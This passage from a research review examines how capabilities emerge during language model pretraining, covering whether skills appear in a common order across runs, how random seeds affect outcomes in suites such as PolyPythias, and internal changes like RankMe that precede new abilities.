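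The fluctuations are also small. Over the last 50,000 steps, the median difference between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart was 0.011 bits per byte, compared with 0.12 between runs with different seeds and 0.48 between model sizes. A pooled analysis of late Pythia checkpoints would therefore mainly describe differences in size.

### Fitting one model to both kinds of data

None of these studies estimates capability factors within runs and across models and then compares them. Truong and colleagues name shared abilities across benchmarks as future work. A suitable analysis would start from the scores of many runs at many checkpoints and fit a factor model with two levels:

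$$y_{it} = \mu + \Lambda_B b_i + u_i + g_i(t) + \Lambda_W w_{it} + e_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the list of scores of run $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\mu$ is the list of overall averages. The factors $b_i$ describe lasting differences between runs, and the factors $w_{it}$ describe how a checkpoint departs from its run's smooth trend $g_i(t)$. The terms $u_i$ and $e_{it}$ are the parts specific to each test. The question is whether the across-model loadings $\Lambda_B$ equal the within-run loadings $\Lambda_W$.

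The researcher would fit the model twice, once with the two sets of loadings forced to be equal and once with each set free, and compare how well each version predicts the scores of runs not used in the fitting. If the equal-loadings version predicts worse, a weaker version could require only that the same tests belong to the same factors. The loadings should again be in points per unit of the factor, not standardized.

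Each test needs a format that even early checkpoints can handle and enough questions to be split in half. If changes in one half of a coding test hardly correlate with changes in the other half, a low correlation between coding and mathematics is little evidence that the two skills are unrelated. The researcher should also run the whole analysis on simulated scores for unrelated skills that have the same learning curves and noise as the real ones. If the simulation also yields a strong within-run factor, the trend correction has failed.

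DataDecide has enough runs for this. Restricting the analysis to one model size would keep size from dominating $\Lambda_B$ and still leave 75 runs. But DataDecide's models are so small that they can barely do the harder tests, so the result would mostly concern simple language skills and common knowledge. The K2-Horizon models can do much harder tasks, but there are only six of them, too few to estimate $\Lambda_B$ confidently for more than one or two factors.

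## Whether capabilities appear in the same order in every run

Skills appear in broadly the same order in different training runs. How closely the orders agree depends on the score a model must reach to count as having learned a skill, and on how the researcher ranks skills that a model never learns.

### A test of 91 tasks

Liu, Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026). They proposed that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", in which skills appear in a stable order and a skill that combines simpler ones appears after them.

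The test has 91 tasks, most of them simple enough for a model with a billion parameters to learn eventually. Of these, 53 require a single step, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composites that chain such steps. For example, the model may have to turn "run" into "RUNNING", or translate "hola" and spell the English word backwards. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one.

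The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints each from Pythia, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models and from two LLM360 models, Amber and the more code-oriented Crystal. In the main comparison, a task's emergence point was the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80%. The researchers ranked the tasks by emergence point within each model, then computed the correlation between the rankings for every pair of models.

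Across 45 pairs of models, the correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.81 would mean that roughly four in five pairs of tasks come in the same order in both models, compared with half by chance. Copying and working out whom a pronoun refers to came early, followed by changing letters to upper or lower case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks.

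Models of similar size often agreed more closely than models from the same developer. OLMo 2 1B correlated at 0.92 with Pythia-1.4B, which a different group trained on different text, but at only 0.72 with OLMo 2 13B. Amber and Crystal correlated at 0.87 despite their different mixtures of prose and code.

Composites mostly came after their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it came before one of them, and in three it came before both. If a composite and its two components emerged in random order without ties, each outcome would occur about 25 times. (The paper does not explain how 38 composites give 76 cases.)

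This pattern doesn't show that a model must learn the components before the composite. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with independent errors. It will get both right only about 72% of the time, so the composite will reach 80% accuracy later than its parts even if combining them takes no extra skill. A composite that a model never learns also counts as coming no earlier than its parts. Twelve of the 38 composites end with spelling a word backwards, and models usually scored zero on tasks of this kind throughout training.

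All three cases where a composite appeared before both of its components involve giving a first letter. One possible reason is that the component task uses whole sentences, while the composites use single words. Some composites also have a shortcut. "Hello" and "hola" start with the same letter, so a model can sometimes give the first letter of a translation without translating.

The researchers also predicted the learning curves of 26 composite tasks from the models' internal activity. For each task, they averaged the activity at the end of prompts that the model answered correctly, then predicted each composite's curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variance, depending on the model. But these figures are squared correlations between smoothed curves that mostly rise, so almost any rising prediction would score fairly well.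 The average errors, which are more informative, ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points and grew by 13.5 points on average when the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions. Composites' curves therefore seem to share something that the curves of simple tasks don't capture.

### Ties, short tests and widely spaced checkpoints

Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place in its order, and these ties alone can produce a high correlation between models. Suppose two models learn the same 45 of 90 tasks in unrelated orders and never learn the other 45. The expected rank correlation between their orders is 0.86. If they instead learn the same 72 tasks in unrelated orders, it is 0.48.

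Such a correlation shows that the same tasks are too hard for both models, but not whether the models learned the other tasks in the same order. Shared failures could also explain why small models from different developers agree so well. A correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would settle this, but the study's comparisons include the unlearned tasks.

Some tasks probably tie at the first checkpoint too. Liu and colleagues describe their checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints would be 15 billion tokens apart in a Pythia run and 50 billion apart over the first trillion tokens of a longer run. Pythia models learn simple word forms within their first 10 billion tokens, so a model may already pass several of the easiest tasks at the first checkpoint. The order in which it learned them is then unknown, and a composite task that emerged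 in the same interval as its components counts as emerging no earlier than they did.

Several of the tests are also very short. Six of the simple tasks have a dozen questions or fewer, and one has only five. The three logic tasks have 12 questions each, with answers such as true or false. A model guessing at random would get at least 10 of 12 right, enough to pass the 80% threshold, about 2% of the time. If its guesses were independent at each of 20 checkpoints, it would pass at least once in about a third of runs.

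To guard against such accidents, the researchers repeated the analysis, requiring the score to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row. They also tried a 50% threshold, and thresholds relative to the best score each model achieved on the task. They excluded Pythia-2.8B from these repeat analyses, which left 36 pairs of models.

| Definition of emergence | Pairs | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
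|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 80% right, three checkpoints in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% right | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The three-checkpoint rule hardly changed average agreement, so lucky scores are probably not the main reason that models disagree. Relative thresholds lowered agreement far more. Item response theory can help explain why, and can help determine whether the lower figure is evidence against a common order.

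### The order that a single ability predicts

Suppose that one ability $\theta$ determines a model's expected score on every task, through the same curve that item response theory uses for single questions. A task with difficulty $b_j$ and discrimination $a_j$ passes an absolute threshold $c$ when the ability reaches

$$\theta_j(c) = b_j + \frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{a_j}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

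If every discrimination is 1, this is $b_j + \operatorname{logit}(c)$. Changing the threshold then moves every task's passing point by the same amount, so tasks with equal discriminations pass in order of difficulty in both fast and slow runs. Unlike growth rates, this order is the same whether training is measured in tokens or in computation.

When two tasks have unequal discriminations, the formula gives the threshold at which their order changes. If the earlier pair of questions are treated as tasks, A with $b = 0$ and $a = 1$ and B with $b = 0.5$ and $a = 3$, then A passes first at thresholds below about 68% and B at higher ones. At 80%, for example, A passes at an ability of 1.39 and B at 0.96.

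Differences like this are likely in practice because a task's score is an average over its questions. The score rises gradually, like A's, if the questions vary widely in difficulty, and steeply, like B's, if they are about equally hard. The two orders are equally correct, since one shows which task a model begins to manage first and the other shows which it masters first.

Capabilities should still appear in the same order in every run at any one threshold, provided that each task has the same difficulty and discrimination across runs. Differences in order beyond measurement noise would therefore mean that some tasks are relatively easier for some models, or that more than one ability is involved.

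Unrelated skills can also appear in the same order in every run, so a consistent order doesn't prove that there is only one ability. For example, vocabulary might always develop before arithmetic because ordinary text contains more practice for it.

### Why relative thresholds give less agreement

A relative threshold asks when a task reaches some fraction of the model's own best score. When a task is far too hard for a model, its expected score is approximately $e^{a(\theta - b)}$. If the ability ends the run at $\theta_{\text{end}}$ and the score peaks there, the task reaches half its best score at

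$$\theta \approx \theta_{\text{end}} - \frac{0.69}{a}$$

The formula no longer contains difficulty, so all tasks that are far too hard for the model and have the same discrimination reach half their best score at nearly the same moment, just before the end of the run. The table shows this for a run that ends at an ability of 3, on tasks with a discrimination of 1.

| Difficulty | Final score | Ability at which the score reaches 50% | Ability at which it reaches half the final score |
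|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 73% | 2 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 27% | Never | 2.14 |
| 6 | 5% | Never | 2.28 |
| 8 | 0.7% | Never | 2.30 |

Without noise, the last column would still rank the tasks by difficulty. But the last two tasks differ by only 0.02 units of ability, too little for any realistic set of checkpoints to detect. A score of 0.7% on a test of 170 questions is about one right answer, so the emergence point would be whichever checkpoint first happened to get a question right. If the tasks differ in discrimination, that determines the order of those far beyond the model's ability, and difficulty hardly matters.

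Relative thresholds can therefore make two runs that follow the same order of difficulty appear to acquire capabilities in very different orders, especially if one model is much stronger. The weak model may be unable to do a task on which the strong one reaches 95%, so crossing the threshold reflects real learning in the strong model's run and little more than chance in the weak model's.

The published correlations fit this explanation. The order in which tasks reached half of the model's best score correlated at 0.87 between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, two fairly weak models. Between Pythia-1.4B and OLMo 2 13B, the correlation was only 0.09 on that measure, but 0.72 when the threshold was 50% correct answers. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a weak model may pass a threshold relative to its own best score early without any real competence at the task.

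*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) gives direct evidence that, on a relative measure, tokens can appear to be learned early only because the models never really learned them. The researchers trained five models with 124 million parameters each and tracked their predictions for a million tokens, each in its own context. They defined a token's "age of acquisition" as the step at which the model's error on it has fallen halfway from chance to the lowest level it ever reaches. They then looked at 122 examples that were among the earliest 1% by this measure and also among the 1% least predictable from the preceding four tokens. In 96% of these examples, the model never improved on chance by more than 5%.

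The average of about 0.5 under relative thresholds is thus weak evidence against a common order. Tasks that neither model learns inflate the average of about 0.8 under absolute thresholds, which makes it unreliable evidence for a common order. A fairer comparison would use only tasks on which both models eventually score above, say, 90%. An absolute threshold of 50% would then be nearly the same as a relative threshold of half the best score, so the choice between them would matter little.

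### Shared stages of word prediction

A common order is clearest in how models learn to predict ordinary text. An $n$-gram model predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it, using counts from the training text. A unigram model uses only each word's frequency, a bigram model uses the previous word, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four.

Chang and colleagues found that their five models passed through similar stages in the same order. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, when their predictions most resembled a unigram model's, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". Their predictions then resembled those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models, in that order. By 10,000 steps, they generally produced coherent sentences.

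*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extended this to 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint separately. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used one of three architectures: transformer, Mamba or RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next. The researchers trained 18 of the models themselves, six of each architecture, on the same text in the same order.

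They predicted the probability that a model gives to a word from three measurements: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. The weights on the three measurements changed in three phases:

1. The weight on word frequency rises sharply, and so does the weight on similarity of meaning.
2. The weight on frequency falls while the weight on 5-gram probability rises.
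3. The weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

Every model went through these phases in the same order. When the influence of frequency peaked, the three measurements explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in a model's predictions. That share then fell but stayed above half, even in the largest models. From step 80 onward, the predictions of the 18 newly trained models correlated with one another at 0.93 or more at each step, even between architectures.

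The timing varied much more than the order. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but in a family based on GPT-2, the larger model entered them later. Small models also kept relying on word frequency more than large ones did. The Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 200 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how these architectures would behave in a long run.

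One would expect this order from the statistics of text. A common word appears many times in the first batch of training text, while a particular five-word sequence may not recur for billions of tokens, so almost any system that learns from this text would estimate word frequencies first. Michaelov and colleagues similarly suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be what mainly determines the phases. The models could therefore agree on the order without sharing anything as specific as a set of abilities. The phases also come before most of what benchmarks measure, since the larger Pythia models begin to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks only in the third phase.

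Chang and colleagues argue that some later learning depends on earlier learning. Their models often showed sudden changes in error on the same example at a similar point in each run, although the order of the training text differed between runs. The cause can't be the text that the model had just been trained on, so they conclude that the model must first have reached some necessary state. They also mention research in which models acquired grammatical skills in a consistent order, although most skills improved in parallel from the start of training. A consistent order is therefore compatible with dependence between skills but doesn't establish it.

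### Comparing a run's order with finished models

Researchers can also compare the order within a run with the order of difficulty across finished models, but both rankings have to use the same threshold. Ranking tasks by the finished models' average scores can give the wrong order. Suppose the abilities of finished models follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Task A from the earlier example has an average score of 50% and task B only about 33%, so A looks easier. But 17% of the models score above 80% on B, and only 8% do on A. In a training run with an 80% threshold, B would emerge first. The two orders would differ even though the same ability and the same two curves produced both.

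A better comparison would have three steps:

1. Estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination from finished models, leaving out relatives of the model whose run is under study.
2. Use these to calculate the ability at which each task should pass the threshold, and rank the tasks by it.
3. Correlate this ranking with the emergence order in the run, using only tasks that the run eventually passes.

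The finished models should be pretrained only, because later training to follow instructions can change which tasks are easy. Some must also be weak, because current large models would pass nearly all the simple tasks in the study by Liu and colleagues, leaving those tasks tied as the easiest. Even with suitable models, noise will keep the correlation below 1, so it should be compared with the agreement between two runs that differ only in their seed.

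### Mathematical skills and the school curriculum

*From Next-Token to Mathematics* (Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, 2024, revised 2025) tested checkpoints and finished models on newly generated mathematics problems. The problems covered 44 skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, in the Common Core, the school standards that many American states use. Skills appeared during pretraining in an order that correlated with the school curriculum, although the training text came in random order. In the part of this work that used checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo models, described in *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), simple arithmetic tended to come before algebra.

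An earlier analysis in the same project gives a detailed example of such an order. By the end of training, Pythia-12B answered at least 30% of questions correctly on only seven of the 44 skills. After 28,000 steps, it was best at a kindergarten skill, adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, it did about equally well on two first-grade skills, both word problems with numbers up to 20. Around the middle of training, it began to manage a sixth-grade skill, evaluating expressions with exponents, although it never reached 30% on most skills from earlier grades.

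Finished models depart from the school order at a similar point. Mishra and colleagues tested 22 of them, and every one scored higher on sixth-grade problems than on fourth- or fifth-grade ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, got 77% of the fifth-grade problems right and 90% of the sixth-grade ones. This modestly suggests that the order in which skills appear within a run resembles their order of difficulty across models, even where both differ from the order in which children learn. But the evidence is limited to a single skill in one run of a weak model, and to grade averages that include several other skills.

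The same tests also show that no single order of difficulty fits all finished models. Gemma 7B and phi-2 had nearly the same overall score, 62% and 63%, but differed widely on two fourth-grade skills. Gemma 7B scored 94% on multi-digit arithmetic and 19% on comparing fractions, while phi-2 scored 22% and 90%. If 80% is the threshold for having learned a skill, each model has learned one that the other hasn't, so they can't both be on the same sequence. The models' checkpoints aren't public, but they would almost certainly show these two skills emerging in opposite orders. Two emergence orders can have a high rank correlation over dozens of tasks and still contain reversals this large.

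Some agreement with the school curriculum is unsurprising. Schools generally teach simple operations before the ones that build on them, and problems for young children use small numbers and few steps, which would make them easier for nearly any learner. Small sums are probably also more common than long division in ordinary text. The correlation therefore doesn't show that models learn mathematics the way children do.

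Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, found a clear exception in a 5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch only on text suitable for fifth grade and below, 88 billion tokens filtered from educational web pages. The finished model was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first. The researchers also doubt that grade levels measure difficulty well for models. Neighbouring standards sometimes involve the same operation and differ only in how fluently a child should perform it, which may matter little for a model.

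This evidence suggests how much a common order may depend on similar training text, though it comes from one finished model and doesn't show the order in which that model learned. Li and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on the unfiltered web pages. The two did about equally well on elementary-school mathematics, but the gap widened with each later grade. On eighth-grade problems, the model trained on filtered text solved fewer than half as many as the other, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Training larger models on the filtered text didn't help, as all three sizes, from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters, scored near the bottom on those problems.

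Scale therefore couldn't make up for missing material. The Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 models were trained on different datasets, all of which include large amounts of general web text. Their agreement shows that skills appear in the same order despite ordinary differences between training sets. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer withheld the material for an early skill, or supplied the material for a late one first.

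## Repeated runs of the same recipe

Models from different developers differ in data, architecture, size and settings at once, so researchers can't trace a difference in their development to any one of these. They also can't tell from a single run which results are peculiar to it. If arithmetic stalls for 20,000 steps, the stall might come from the training recipe or from that run's starting weights. Researchers can find out by training the same recipe again with a different seed.

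Repeats are rare because each takes as much compute as the original run. *ReScraper* (2026), a paper on cleaning web text for training, reports five seeds only for its smallest model, which has 400 million parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three seeds per training method at 3 billion parameters.

To save compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the variation in scores between runs from the variation over the last few checkpoints of one run. But training runs aren't ergodic, so variation over time within one run needn't match variation between runs. In the late Pythia checkpoints that Kishino and colleagues analysed, predictions differed about ten times as much between seeds as between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, though benchmark scores might behave differently.

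### Fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues described the main public collection of repeated runs in *PolyPythias* (2025). They trained 45 new models, nine at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and released about 7,000 checkpoints. Counting the original Pythia models, there are ten runs of each size.

| Suite | Model sizes | Runs | Checkpoints per run | Public |
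|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2022) | One | 25 | 28, for five of the runs | Yes |
| GPT-2 repeats (2021) | 124M, 355M | 10 in total | 600 | Yes |
| Madaan and colleagues (2024) | 7B | 10 | 21 | No |
| DataDecide (2025) | 14, from 4M to 1B | 3 per size and data mixture | 6 to 30, as used by Truong and colleagues | Yes |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size | 154 | Yes |

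The PolyPythias seeds changed both the starting weights and the training sequences. The training program shuffles the documents, joins them and cuts the result into pieces of equal length, so two runs learn from the same documents but different sequences. (Trott incorrectly describes the runs as sharing the same data order.) A difference between two PolyPythias runs can therefore come from the starting weights or the sequences. Madaan and colleagues changed only the starting weights.

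Accuracy followed nearly the same curve in almost every run of a given size. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, it fell across runs at every size except 410 million parameters, most of all in the smallest models. In a single run, this drop might have looked like chance, but its recurrence across runs suggests that it results from the recipe.

Individual answers varied more than total scores. To compare the runs' answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

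$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. With four options chosen equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. The researchers suspect that kappa peaked early because all the runs tended to give the same wrong answers at first. After step 10,000, each run's answers became steadily more like its own final answers, while agreement between runs stayed flat. So runs with similar scores had settled on partly different sets of right answers.

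The researchers also measured how accurately simple classifiers could read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity. Across model sizes, the accuracy trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average. But the calculation combined seven tasks and all checkpoints, so much of the correlation probably reflects the general rise in accuracy during training and differences in task difficulty.

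Two runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were clear outliers. Their final accuracy was unusually low, and they were the only runs whose training loss had sudden spikes. To study how their weights developed, van der Wal and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts checkpoints into a few states according to statistics of the weights. Stable runs went through five states in order. The two outliers never made the usual transition from the third state to the fourth, and later returned to earlier states. Their weights began to deviate long before their scores fell, but this deviation was little use as an early warning because reliable predictions of final performance needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

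The states also don't seem to predict much about ordinary runs. The time spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in final scores at 410 million parameters, where the outliers dominate, but an average of 46% at the four smaller sizes. With ten runs and four independent predictors, random numbers would explain about 44% on average.

### When runs converge and diverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size to track how alike the models' predictions were during training. For a passage $c$ and a possible next token $w$, they compared the probabilities from two runs, $p$ and $q$:

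$$\text{convergence} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_w p(w \mid c)\,\log\frac{p(w \mid c)}{q(w \mid c)}\right]$$

The average is over pairs of runs and 4,662 positions in a text. Convergence is zero if the runs make identical predictions, and becomes more negative as they move apart. It went through four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Training tokens | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Up to about 34 million | All runs give nearly equal probability to every token |
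| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Up to about 0.5 billion | All runs learn how common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Up to about 4 billion | Runs begin to use context, in different ways |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Up to 300 billion | Predictions become more alike again, mainly in larger models |

Prediction error fell throughout, even during the third phase, so the runs improved while becoming less alike. This is possible because untrained models make much the same mistakes, and there are many ways to reduce those mistakes. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest hardly reconverged and finished about as far apart as they had started.

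Runs agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they began. Seeds might therefore matter more for tests of specific facts than for tests of basic grammar, but the study didn't compare these two kinds of benchmark.

Reconvergence begins at about the time when models form induction heads, parts that help continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilize training. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, also peaks around then, so the timing is weak evidence for their explanation. Their five seeds include seed 3, one of the two outliers at 410 million parameters, so ordinary runs of that size may reconverge more than the results suggest.

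Fehlauer and colleagues also explain why correlations can mislead about convergence. Two untrained models make almost identical predictions, but their tiny differences are random, so the correlation between their errors is near zero. Two models that predict from word frequencies alone can have a correlation near 1 even if one is much more confident than the other. Trott measured correlations between Pythia seeds for preferences such as "gave him the ball" over "gave the ball to him". As this explanation would suggest, the correlations start near zero. They rise sharply after 0.5 to 1 billion tokens, then dip, and in larger models rise again.

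### Skills that only some runs learn

Some skills appear with one seed and never with another. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that failed and one that did well.

As the models grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually. Some runs succeeded with as few as three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. A study with one run per size could therefore find a sudden jump at any of several sizes, or a smooth improvement, depending on the seed.

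Bimodal outcomes make it hard to say what a typical run is. If 60% of runs score 100 and the rest score 0, the mean is 60, a score that no run has. The median is 100, which hides the failures. Reporting the share of runs that succeed and how well those runs do is more informative. Small samples can also miss the split. If half of all runs succeed, three seeds will all have the same outcome a quarter of the time.

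As models get larger, each run can become more consistent while the runs differ more from one another. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models with 80 seeds to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. On the test sentences, a model that always followed the rule would score 100%, and one that always followed the shortcut would score 0%. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

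The clusters remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of marking answers right or wrong, so they are not only a result of that scoring. The evidence from larger language models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a finished model with 500 million parameters, randomized its final attention layer and output layer 80 times, and trained each copy further on news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, some copies scored near zero and others at or above the 25% expected from guessing. But this split mainly reflects which copies had relearned the answer format, and all 80 started with most of their weights in common. The distribution of their losses on the general training text had a single peak, so models with similar overall loss can still differ in a particular skill.

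*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the PolyPythias runs, which cover complete pretraining, with ten seeds at each of the five sizes. In one task, the model had to complete the second copy of a string that had already appeared in the prompt. The emergence point was the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the task, but some smaller models never did. Emergence points were scattered over training, though they came earlier on average in larger models.

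Each task in the main analysis used a single prompt, so some of this scatter may come from the prompt's wording. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, the same model sometimes learned to complete them at different training steps. All ten of the largest models had passed the original prompt, but only seven could complete all the copying prompts.

The order of learning can also depend on the seed. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task where each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. Different runs learned the output bits in different orders, and the bits differed little in difficulty because each required the same kind of calculation. Ordinary skills may therefore emerge in a common order mainly when they differ clearly in difficulty. Liu and colleagues found agreement between different models' emergence orders, but this still needs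 to be compared with the agreement between runs that differ only in their seed.

### Comparing differences between seeds with changes over time

The closest equivalent of the daily-testing study by Schmiedek et al. would train one recipe with many random seeds and give every run the same tests at many checkpoints. The researcher would correlate two tests across runs at a fixed step, and also across steps within each run after removing the trend. If each run is treated as an individual, the individuals share a recipe, so differences in size or developer can't produce the correlations.

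Repeated runs also make it easier to remove the trend. The score of seed $s$ at step $t$ can be written as

$$x_{st} = m_t + u_s + e_{st}$$

where $m_t$ is the average score of all seeds at that step, $u_s$ is the run's lasting advantage, and $e_{st}$ is a temporary departure. Subtracting $m_t$ removes the shared learning curve whatever its shape, so there is no need to fit a line or use first differences. The researcher can then correlate the lasting advantages $u_s$ across seeds and the temporary departures $e_{st}$ within runs.

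This works less well if some runs learn faster than others. Suppose two skills normally gain 10 points per checkpoint and one run is a checkpoint behind on both. It will be 10 points below average on both until the other runs level off and it catches up. The resulting correlation comes from a real difference in pace and isn't evidence of a special link between the two skills. Comparing runs at equal training loss instead of equal steps would help show how much of the correlation comes from pace.

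Failed runs can also create a strong correlation. If two of ten runs fail and score five standard deviations below the others on two otherwise unrelated tests, the expected correlation across all ten is about 0.8. Excluding the failed runs gives a better picture of ordinary runs, but the recipe produces failures too, so a study should report the correlation with and without them.

Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the correlation between two skills. If the skills are unrelated, the correlation across ten seeds has a standard error of about 0.33, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100 seeds. Extra checkpoints are a poor substitute for extra seeds, as in the simulations by von Oertzen and colleagues.

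It is also possible that the seeds don't differ in ability. Madaan and colleagues used a version of ARC-Challenge with 1,165 questions, and scores varied between their seeds with a standard deviation of 0.80 points. If all runs gave the same answers to 815 of the questions and had an even chance of getting each of the other 350 right, their scores would vary by the same amount even though no run was better than another.

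Image classifiers seem to behave much like this. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that some seeds gave accuracies more than a percentage point higher than others. But after long training, a seed that did well on one half of the test images was hardly more likely to do well on the other half. A study of language models should therefore apply the split-half check to differences between seeds as well as to changes within a run.

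Nobody appears to have published this comparison for capability scores. Madaan and colleagues had suitable data from 13 benchmarks but didn't report how scores on different benchmarks correlated across their runs. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) used the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias runs to estimate how much results on individual questions vary between seeds. Questions from HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and PIQA (a test of everyday physical knowledge) varied more than the others, but this doesn't show which abilities vary together.

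A researcher could make the comparison with PolyPythias now, but only for simple skills. The models did no better than guessing on four of the eight benchmarks that van der Wal and colleagues used, so differences between seeds on those are mostly noise. The other four cover elementary science, physical common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. None tests coding or mathematics, and four benchmarks are too few to compare factor structures in any detail.

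Seeds may matter less in larger models, since the larger Pythia models reconverged more and learned simple tasks more reliably. But Zhao and colleagues found the widest splits between seeds near the limit of what a model could learn, and larger models also have limits, on harder tasks. Runs of a very large model with different seeds might therefore all learn to copy text but still differ in whether they can solve a difficult mathematics problem. The K2-Horizon release can't be used to test this because it has only one pretraining run of each size.

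## Experiments on the internal parts of successive checkpoints

Researchers measure a model's internal parts at successive checkpoints, then disable or replace some of them, to investigate whether the model uses the same parts for two capabilities that improve together. This can't be determined from test scores alone.

Timing helps researchers choose which parts to study, but it doesn't show what a part does. If an attention head changes at the checkpoint where arithmetic improves, the change may have made the improvement possible, or the head may have adapted to use the new results. A change elsewhere in the model may also have caused both. If the head changed several checkpoints earlier, the better arithmetic can't have caused that change, but another change may still have caused both.

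### Changes that come before a capability

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for internal changes that precede new capabilities. The study trained six small transformers, with between 405,000 and 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. For each task, Billa tracked how many directions the model's internal activity varied in, using a measure called RankMe:

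$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the activity along direction $i$. If four directions have equal shares, RankMe is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2.

RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps on every task and then recovered. On the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the low point always came before the model reached 50% accuracy. Models often learned the easy tasks during the fall itself, so there was no earlier change to detect. Similarly, in Pythia-2.8B, RankMe on a set of logical ordering puzzles had recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the model began to solve them, while seven easier tests had no such gap.

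The perfect record on hard tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because Billa sorted tasks into easy and hard by when the models learned them, and a change in the first 1,000 steps will precede anything that takes several thousand. The low point also didn't predict which hard task a model would learn first. In Pythia-410M, RankMe fell and recovered on the same ordering puzzles, yet accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. The collapse therefore looks more like an early stage that all models go through than a sign that a model is about to learn a particular capability.

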